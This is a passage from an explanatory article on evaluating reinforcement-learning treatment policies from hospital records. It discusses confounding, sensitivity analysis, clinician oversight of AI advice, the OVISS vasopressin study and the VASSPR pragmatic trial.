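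The reason the adjustment works is less clear. The predicted score depends on the patient, not the policy, so its average is the same under any policy. In a perfect evaluation, subtracting it would leave the difference between two policies unchanged. The fall therefore suggests that the original evaluation did not fully account for severity, either because the network fitted the effect of severity poorly or because some of the 743 variables mattered but were not among the policy's 421. The adjusted reward also omits the extra points for death and good recovery, which may explain part of the fall.

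This adjustment would not help in the drug example either. Because the record doesn't include severity, the model would predict 72.5% survival for every patient, and subtracting the same number from every outcome would leave the drug looking just as harmful.

### Six checks and their limits

Rhee turned the experience into a checklist for studies of this kind:

| Check | Result in the stroke study |
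|---|---|
| Confirm the value with fitted Q-evaluation | The learning programs' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times higher |
| Effective sample size of at least 10% | 0.21% |
| Test against unrecorded factors with an E-value | 4.70 with the standard reward, 18.37 with the penalty |
| Remove initial severity from the reward | The gain with the penalty fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 |
| Compare with methods other than reinforcement learning | The apparent benefit of statins fell by 75% to 90% after the same adjustment |
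| See whether subgroup results hold up | A difference between hospitals vanished after adjustment |

The fourth check is the main addition, and three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician's, did not report it. The third is a common check in medical statistics. An *E-value* is the strength of association that a hidden factor would need, with both the treatment and the outcome, to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

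E = RR + √( RR (RR − 1) )

In the drug example, 37% of treated patients and 18% of untreated ones die, so RR is about 2.06 and E is about 3.5. Severe illness is four times as common among treated patients and makes death at least five times as likely. Both ratios exceed E, so severe illness is strong enough to explain the difference in deaths.

The stroke study's E-values are much harder to interpret. Rhee calculated the risk ratio from the estimated gain divided by its standard error, so the E-value grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the gain stays the same. The reported E-value of 18.37 implies a risk ratio of about 9.4, for an average improvement of 0.06 of a step. Treating all 15 training runs as independent raises the E-value for the same gain to 302. Rhee concludes that a high E-value is not enough to rule out reward-embedded confounding, but here it was also a poor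 measure of how well the result could withstand hidden factors.

The study has other limits. Its only author works for JLK, a medical AI company, and its data come from one registry of large hospitals that follow guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, already received the recommended type of drug, which left little room for improvement. Almost nothing in the recorded state changed between the two decisions, so the study hardly tested whether a policy can plan a sequence of treatments. It also did not try every combination of its five algorithm families and 14 rewards. In a first comparison using one reward, no family showed a convincing gain over physicians, and only CQL went through the later adjustments. The checklist comes from the same data and has not been tested independently.

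### Recording more and checking the balance

The most direct remedy for confounding is to record the missing information. If severity were recorded in the drug example, importance sampling could correct the comparison. Each of the 100 mildly ill patients who got the drug would count five times, and each of the 400 severely ill ones 1.25 times, so half of the weighted group would be severely ill, as in the whole population. Weighting the untreated patients in the same way would give correct estimates of 75% with the drug and 70% without it.

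This remedy reduces precision. The effective sample size for stopping the drug falls from 500 to 320, and adding more variables would usually lower it further. Hospitals also cannot go back and record what a doctor noticed ten years ago. Outcomes can be missing too, often for reasons related to how patients fared. The stroke study left out about 4,900 patients who had no three-month score, and their strokes had been more severe on average. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, estimate missing rewards from the patient's next recorded state, but they must assume that this state has no separate connection with why the reward is missing.

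*Covariate balance* is a check on the weights: after weighting, patients who received different treatments should look alike on the recorded variables. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to the usual sepsis problem. Earlier studies of this problem with continuous patient states had not modelled clinicians' choices for their evaluations, so the researchers built such a model. They then compared the average states of patients who had received different treatment sequences.

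The groups were not balanced by the usual standard, which requires a difference below 0.25 on the scale used. A weaker standard requires only that weighting make the groups more alike. In the test data, the weights did this for only the first two windows, or eight hours of a three-day course. They did so for four windows when the only treatments were five fluid levels. One reason the weights stopped helping so early is the number of possible treatment sequences. With all 25 treatments, there are 625 sequences after two windows and 390,625 after four, so very few patients share any one of them.

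Two common ways of stabilising the weights made the balance look better than it was. When researchers cap the weights, every patient's weight reaches the cap after enough windows, so all patients count equally. Dividing by the total weight has a similar effect when only one patient received a given sequence, because that patient's weight is divided by itself and becomes 1. In both cases the check compares unweighted groups, so it can't be used to detect that weighting has made the balance worse.

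Spear and colleagues conclude that either these studies have a high risk of bias or the check does not work for long courses of treatment. The second explanation is more likely than they suggest, because under their formula later states should be the same after different earlier treatments. Patients who got vasopressors should have higher blood pressure by the next window than those who did not, even if doctors had chosen the doses at random. So some of the imbalance after the first window may be an effect of treatment.

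Good balance would not rule out confounding either. Spear and colleagues describe balance as necessary but not sufficient for a valid comparison. In the drug example, severity is not in the record, so each choice appears to have had a probability of 50% for every patient, and everyone has a weight of 2. If age is unrelated to severity and treatment, the two groups will match on age even though 80% of one group and 20% of the other are severely ill.

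### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

When nobody can record the hidden factor, researchers can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how much it would have to matter to overturn the result. One common version sets a limit, Γ, on how much the hidden factor can change a patient's odds of getting a treatment. At Γ = 1, the factor has no influence on those odds. In the drug example, the odds of getting the drug are 4 to 1 for severely ill patients and 1 to 4 for mildly ill ones, so the true Γ is 16.

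The 500 untreated patients contribute 41 points to overall survival without the drug (half of 82%). What would have happened to the other 500 without it is unknown, but Γ limits how much worse they could have done:

lowest survival without the drug = 41% + 50% / (1 + Γ × 18/82)

Dividing by Γ instead of multiplying by it gives the highest possible survival.

| Γ | Possible survival if everyone stops the drug |
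|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 76% to 86% |
| 3 | 71% to 88% |
| 16 | 52% to 90% |
| No limit | 41% to 91% |

Stopping the drug looks better than the clinicians' 72.5% as long as Γ is below about 2.7. Someone has to judge whether doctors could respond that strongly to something missing from the record, because this cannot be determined from the records. At the true Γ of 16, the range includes the correct 70% but gives no reason to stop or continue the drug.

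The last row is a *worst-case bound*, calculated without any assumption about the hidden factor. The corresponding range for giving everyone the drug is 31.5% to 81.5%. The clinicians' 72.5% falls inside both ranges, so worst-case bounds cannot show that either policy is an improvement. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) also consider such bounds too wide to identify the better treatment.

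Namkoong and colleagues also show that the problem grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A Γ of only 1.2 at each of 18 decisions could make a patient's weight wrong by a factor of up to 1.2¹⁸, or about 27. To get useful bounds, they assume that a hidden factor affects only one decision. Their sepsis example compares two policies that differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the start. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded factors often influence this first choice, for instance when undiagnosed heart failure delays the diagnosis of sepsis. They assume that the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. That assumption is much less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, because doctors adjust both repeatedly while watching the patient.

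How the hidden factor behaves over time also matters. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, distinguish factors that are independent from one decision to the next, which might include who is on duty, from lasting ones such as an undiagnosed illness. They work out which assumptions allow an accurate estimate of a policy's value and give methods for those cases. In a sepsis simulator, their methods did much better than ones that ignored confounding. In a hospital, researchers would need to know which kind of hidden factor they had before choosing a method.

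### Hospitals that prescribe differently

An *instrumental variable* is something that changes which treatment patients get but has no other connection with how they fare. Suppose two hospitals admit the same mix of patients and give the same care, except that one gives the drug to 70% of them and the other to 30%. Survival will be 73.5% at the first and 71.5% at the second. Dividing the 2-point difference in survival by the 40-point difference in prescribing gives the drug's true effect, 5 points, even if no one recorded severity.

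Each hospital would need about 7,800 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Other differences between the hospitals can also easily bias the estimate. If better nursing at the first hospital saved another 2% of its patients, the estimate would double to 10 points.

Rhee tried this approach with 6,458 stroke patients who had atrial fibrillation, using how often each hospital prescribed anticoagulants as the instrument. The hospitals prescribed differently, but in 10 of 28 checks other differences correlated with those prescribing habits. The estimate was also too imprecise to show whether the drugs helped or harmed. Sepsis would be harder still, because a hospital that favours vasopressors probably gives more of them throughout a patient's stay. Comparing hospitals could at best estimate the effect of that whole habit, not of a particular dose in one of eighteen windows.

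## Clinicians as the final check, and trials on patients

A doctor at the bedside can often see what the record leaves out, such as how ill a patient looks, and can reject a recommendation that ignores it. This is one reason to use a learned policy as advice and leave the decision to the doctor. The protection this gives depends on what the doctor sees and how well doctors recognise bad advice.

### Offering several treatments

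When survival is the only reward, many treatments have nearly the same value, even if their side effects differ. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a *set-valued policy*, which gives the doctor a list of near-equivalent treatments to choose from according to side effects, cost or the patient's wishes.

A margin, ζ, controls how long the lists are. In every state, the policy has to satisfy

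V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s)

Here V* is the best achievable value, and V^π is the value if the doctor always picks the worst treatment on each list.

The obvious method is to list each treatment whose Q-value is within the margin, assuming the best choices afterwards. In the two-step example, the best policy gives 75% survival, so a 15% margin allows anything down to about 64%. Treatment A followed by the best later choices gives 65%, so A is listed. In the good state, C is also listed, because its 80% is within 15% of D's 90%. A doctor following the lists could therefore choose A and then C, which gives only 60% survival, below the 64% limit.

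Tang and colleagues' method instead values each treatment by assuming the doctor will later pick the worst one listed. It therefore values A at 60% and removes it from the list. It values B at 68% and keeps it, so the doctor can still choose between C and D in the good state. Tang and colleagues proved that suitable lists exist if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Neither condition holds for their sepsis data, where a death scores −100.

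They tried a margin of 5% on 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, and half of the states had more than one treatment listed. One doubly robust method estimated a value of 91.6 for the single best treatments and 84.3 for the lists, a loss of 8%. A weighted version gave 92.2 and 89.7, a loss of about 3%. The clinicians' recorded average was 73.1. These estimates spread the choice across the treatments on each list, so they don't measure what a doctor would gain by using extra knowledge of the patient to choose.

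Sicker patients had fewer alternatives. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable, but their definition probably contributes too, because the margin is a percentage of the value, which is on a scale from −100 to +100. A 5% margin allows a loss of 2.25 percentage points of survival in a state where 95% of patients survive, but only 0.25 points where 55% survive.

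The program often listed very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues explain this by suggesting that some patients are so ill that the outcome is similar either way. Hidden differences between patients could also produce this result, as could too few cases, since a treatment needed only five recorded cases to qualify. A doctor offered the maximum dose or nothing would learn little about what to do, and might wrongly conclude that the choice did not matter.

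### Inspecting a policy before anyone uses it

Clinicians can also check a policy before it is used on patients. In their ventilator study, Roggeveen and colleagues trained models to choose two settings, the pressure left in the lungs after each breath and the fraction of oxygen in the gas. They made two policies from each model. One chose the settings with the highest Q-value, and the other could move each setting by at most one level from its current one. Among the policies that scored well under both the original reward and the reweighted ones, they selected the best 100 for clinicians to inspect.

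Inspection revealed a fault in one model, even though it had scored in the top tenth on every value estimate. The model gave unusually low values to one combination, a pressure of 10–14 with 80–100% oxygen, so a policy based on the model would rarely recommend that combination, even for patients who needed it. Roggeveen and colleagues thought this bias could be serious enough to rule the model out.

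At the bedside, the doctor would see a chart of *delta-Q*, the Q-value of the policy's choice minus the Q-value of the doctor's choice. A sudden change would prompt the doctor to reassess the patient. But delta-Q comes from the same model that the doctor is checking. If a policy always picks the setting with the highest Q-value, delta-Q can never be negative, so a positive value is not evidence that the policy is better.

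Both safeguards have drawbacks. The restricted policy makes hourly decisions across four levels of pressure and needs three hours to go from the lowest to the highest. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' choices can be better than the restricted policy's when a patient needs a large change quickly. Inspection takes a lot of expert time and favours policies that clinicians can explain, so they might find it hard to tell a real but unfamiliar improvement from a bias.

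### Making no recommendation

When there is too little data, a system can abstain and leave the doctor to treat the patient as usual, as Decision-Point RL did for most decisions about low blood pressure. The doctor is then shown no dose, but ideally sees a note explaining that too few similar patients were treated differently.

Such a system gives no help with unusual patients, for whom doctors may most want it. Abstaining also produces no new evidence, so if doctors continue as before, the next set of records will have the same gaps. And doctors may misread an abstention as approval of the current treatment, when it only means that the program cannot compare the alternatives.

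### How often doctors stopped unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to advice like the AI Clinician's. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six sepsis patients, choosing hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

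The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, so the results don't measure how often the real AI Clinician gives unsafe advice. The doctors believed the advice came from a system that had done well on past records but had never been tested prospectively.

After each case, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%), which leaves about 13 that would have gone ahead. The 92% rejection rate in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Counting those requests as rejections is reasonable if a senior colleague is available and would catch the error.

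The doctors also stopped 29% of the 152 safe recommendations. If a system made 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe, doctors responding at these rates would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and 261 safe ones. Unsafe advice would make up 2.6% of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 10% of all recommendations, but about three-quarters of their interventions would block safe advice.

Unsafe advice also affected what doctors prescribed. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. In the AI Clinician's table, 0.08 is the upper limit of the lowest non-zero dose level. Doctors who changed their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion.

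In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors, about 5% of the 38, gave in and allowed a dose they had planned to stop.

The explanations did not clearly help. The screen showed four kinds, including the difference in Q-value between treatments and the inputs that had most influenced the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of the doctors. They looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 looks against 704 for safe advice, but nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. The explanations got an average of 94 looks when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.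 Doctors did not look more at the explanations they said were more useful.

Doctors might catch fewer errors on a real ward than in the simulation. They would be busier, and they would probably see unsafe advice less often than one time in three, which could make them less watchful. The unsafe doses in the simulation were also extreme, and a moderately wrong dose would be harder to spot.

The most valuable recommendations from a policy meant to outperform clinicians are those that doctors would not have chosen, but at the bedside these can look like mistakes. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". Doctors can stop a plainly dangerous dose, but neither they nor the program can determine from one patient whether an unfamiliar dose is better on average, because that requires comparing many patients.

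### OVISS: a rule for starting vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually get norepinephrine as their first vasopressor, and doctors may add vasopressin as a second. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) looked for a better rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. They learned the rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, using a reward that combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

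The researchers then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals:

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start, micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

When doctors' actions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). This validation used further records, and the rule did not guide any of these patients' treatment. The paper calls for randomised trials before doctors use the rule.

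The association is also fragile, with an E-value of only 1.46. A hidden factor with a strength of about 1.27 could bring the upper end of the interval to 1. The OVISS records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors removed or drained it, and either could be such a factor.

Changes to the analysis weakened the result further. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. The result was no longer statistically significant with two-hour windows, or with equal weights for all parts of the reward.

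As a check, Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked at whether a death fell in an odd or even time block, which vasopressin should not affect. They found no significant association, but the interval, 0.94 to 1.44, is too wide to rule out a bias as large as the reported benefit.

Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give less reason for optimism. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on interpreting AI studies, cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04, and advises caution because the OVISS benefit is larger than expected. But those trials did not test this rule, and an analysis of one suggested that vasopressin helped patients with less severe shock, so starting earlier could still be better. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives the range in current guidelines as about 0.25 to 0.50 and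 considers the best timing uncertain.

In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, intensive care physician Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings.

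### From records to patients

Good results on past records do not guarantee good results in use. Festor and colleagues mention an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse once hospitals used it.

RL-DITR, a learned policy that recommends insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes, has been tested on patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023) reports a small feasibility trial. Insulin is a convenient place to start because doctors can measure its effect on blood sugar within hours, whereas a death from sepsis may come weeks after the dose that contributed to it.

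A feasibility trial can show that doctors are able to use a system and may reveal common problems, but it provides much less evidence about rare harms. If none of 20 patients had a dangerous fall in blood sugar, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. A small trial also cannot show whether better blood sugar control leads to fewer complications or deaths.

### Randomising within accepted care

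A trial that began before OVISS was published addresses an overlapping question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic … Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, VASSPR, which compares two thresholds for starting vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Staff start the drug when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Each hospital began with a randomly chosen threshold and switched every month. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

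VASSPR tests fixed thresholds, while the OVISS rule also uses lactate, organ failure and time since shock began. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support starting earlier on average, but it would not show that the learned rule identifies which patients should start early. If outcomes are equally good under both thresholds, some patients might still benefit from starting early and others from waiting.

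The trial's planned size was 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. A copy of the registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists the study as active but no longer recruiting.

Randomising treatment removes the problem that made the helpful drug look harmful in the earlier example. If chance decides who gets the drug, severe illness is about equally common in both groups, even though nobody recorded it. A trial would need about 1,250 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the drug's 5-point benefit, far fewer than would be needed to compare two hospitals that prescribe differently.

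A trial also fills gaps in the records. Suppose clinicians give a treatment to 3% of patients in some state. Another 1,000 patients in that state under routine care would add about 30 treated cases. If a trial randomly assigned the treatment to half of them, it would add 500, and researchers would know the exact probability of assignment instead of having to estimate it. A later policy could then use the treatment more freely, or researchers could reject it on good evidence.

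The same trial can test more than one policy. If each of 2,050 patients had an equal chance of being assigned either threshold, any policy that chooses between the two would agree with the assignment for about 1,025 patients, and each of those patients would have a weight of 2. Researchers could use them to estimate how a learned rule for choosing the threshold would have done, provided the rule uses only what was known when treatment was assigned. If researchers learned the rule from the same patients, they would have to test it on others.

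Randomising every decision would lose this advantage. With two options in each of 18 windows, only one patient in 262,144 would match a given policy throughout. It is more practical to randomise once between a learned policy and usual care, or to randomise only the few decisions where the two disagree and both options are acceptable. The lists from a set-valued policy could help identify such decisions, once clinicians had removed implausible pairs such as the maximum dose and no dose.

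A trial in which a policy advises doctors measures the policy and the doctors together. Suppose a policy would save 5 more patients in every hundred if doctors always followed it. If they rejected 29% of its recommendations, as they did with safe advice in the simulation, and those recommendations were no better or worse than the rest, it would save about 3.6 more. The trial would need almost twice as many patients to detect this smaller benefit. Doctors might also apply what they learn from the advice to patients in the comparison group, which is a reason to assign whole hospitals, rather than individual patients, to each group.

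### What a trial may ask of patients

An ethics board allowed VASSPR to enrol patients without individual consent. Peltan and colleagues explain that doctors often have to start vasopressors within minutes, and that the trial adds minimal risk for patients. Both thresholds fall within usual care, doctors can depart from any patient's assigned threshold, and the researchers use only routinely collected data. An independent board reviews safety every six months.

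The trial was described as "minimal risk" even though it was designed to detect a difference of more than five deaths per hundred patients. The argument is that patients would have been treated somewhere in this range of thresholds anyway, depending on the hospital and doctor, without anyone learning which threshold was better. This argument holds only if both strategies are acceptable for the individual patient. A threshold can be common across hospitals and still be wrong for someone with a particular heart condition, so doctors need to be free to override it. Overrides make the trial less informative, and they would reintroduce confounding if researchers compared patients by the treatment they received instead of the one they were assigned.

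The same argument applies to a learned policy only while its recommendations stay within accepted care. A trial within that range can thoroughly test a rarely used treatment. If the results change practice, the accepted range may shift, and a later trial could go a little further. To test a dose that almost no clinician would give, researchers would need other evidence that it was safe, and consent from patients or their families, who may have only minutes to decide.
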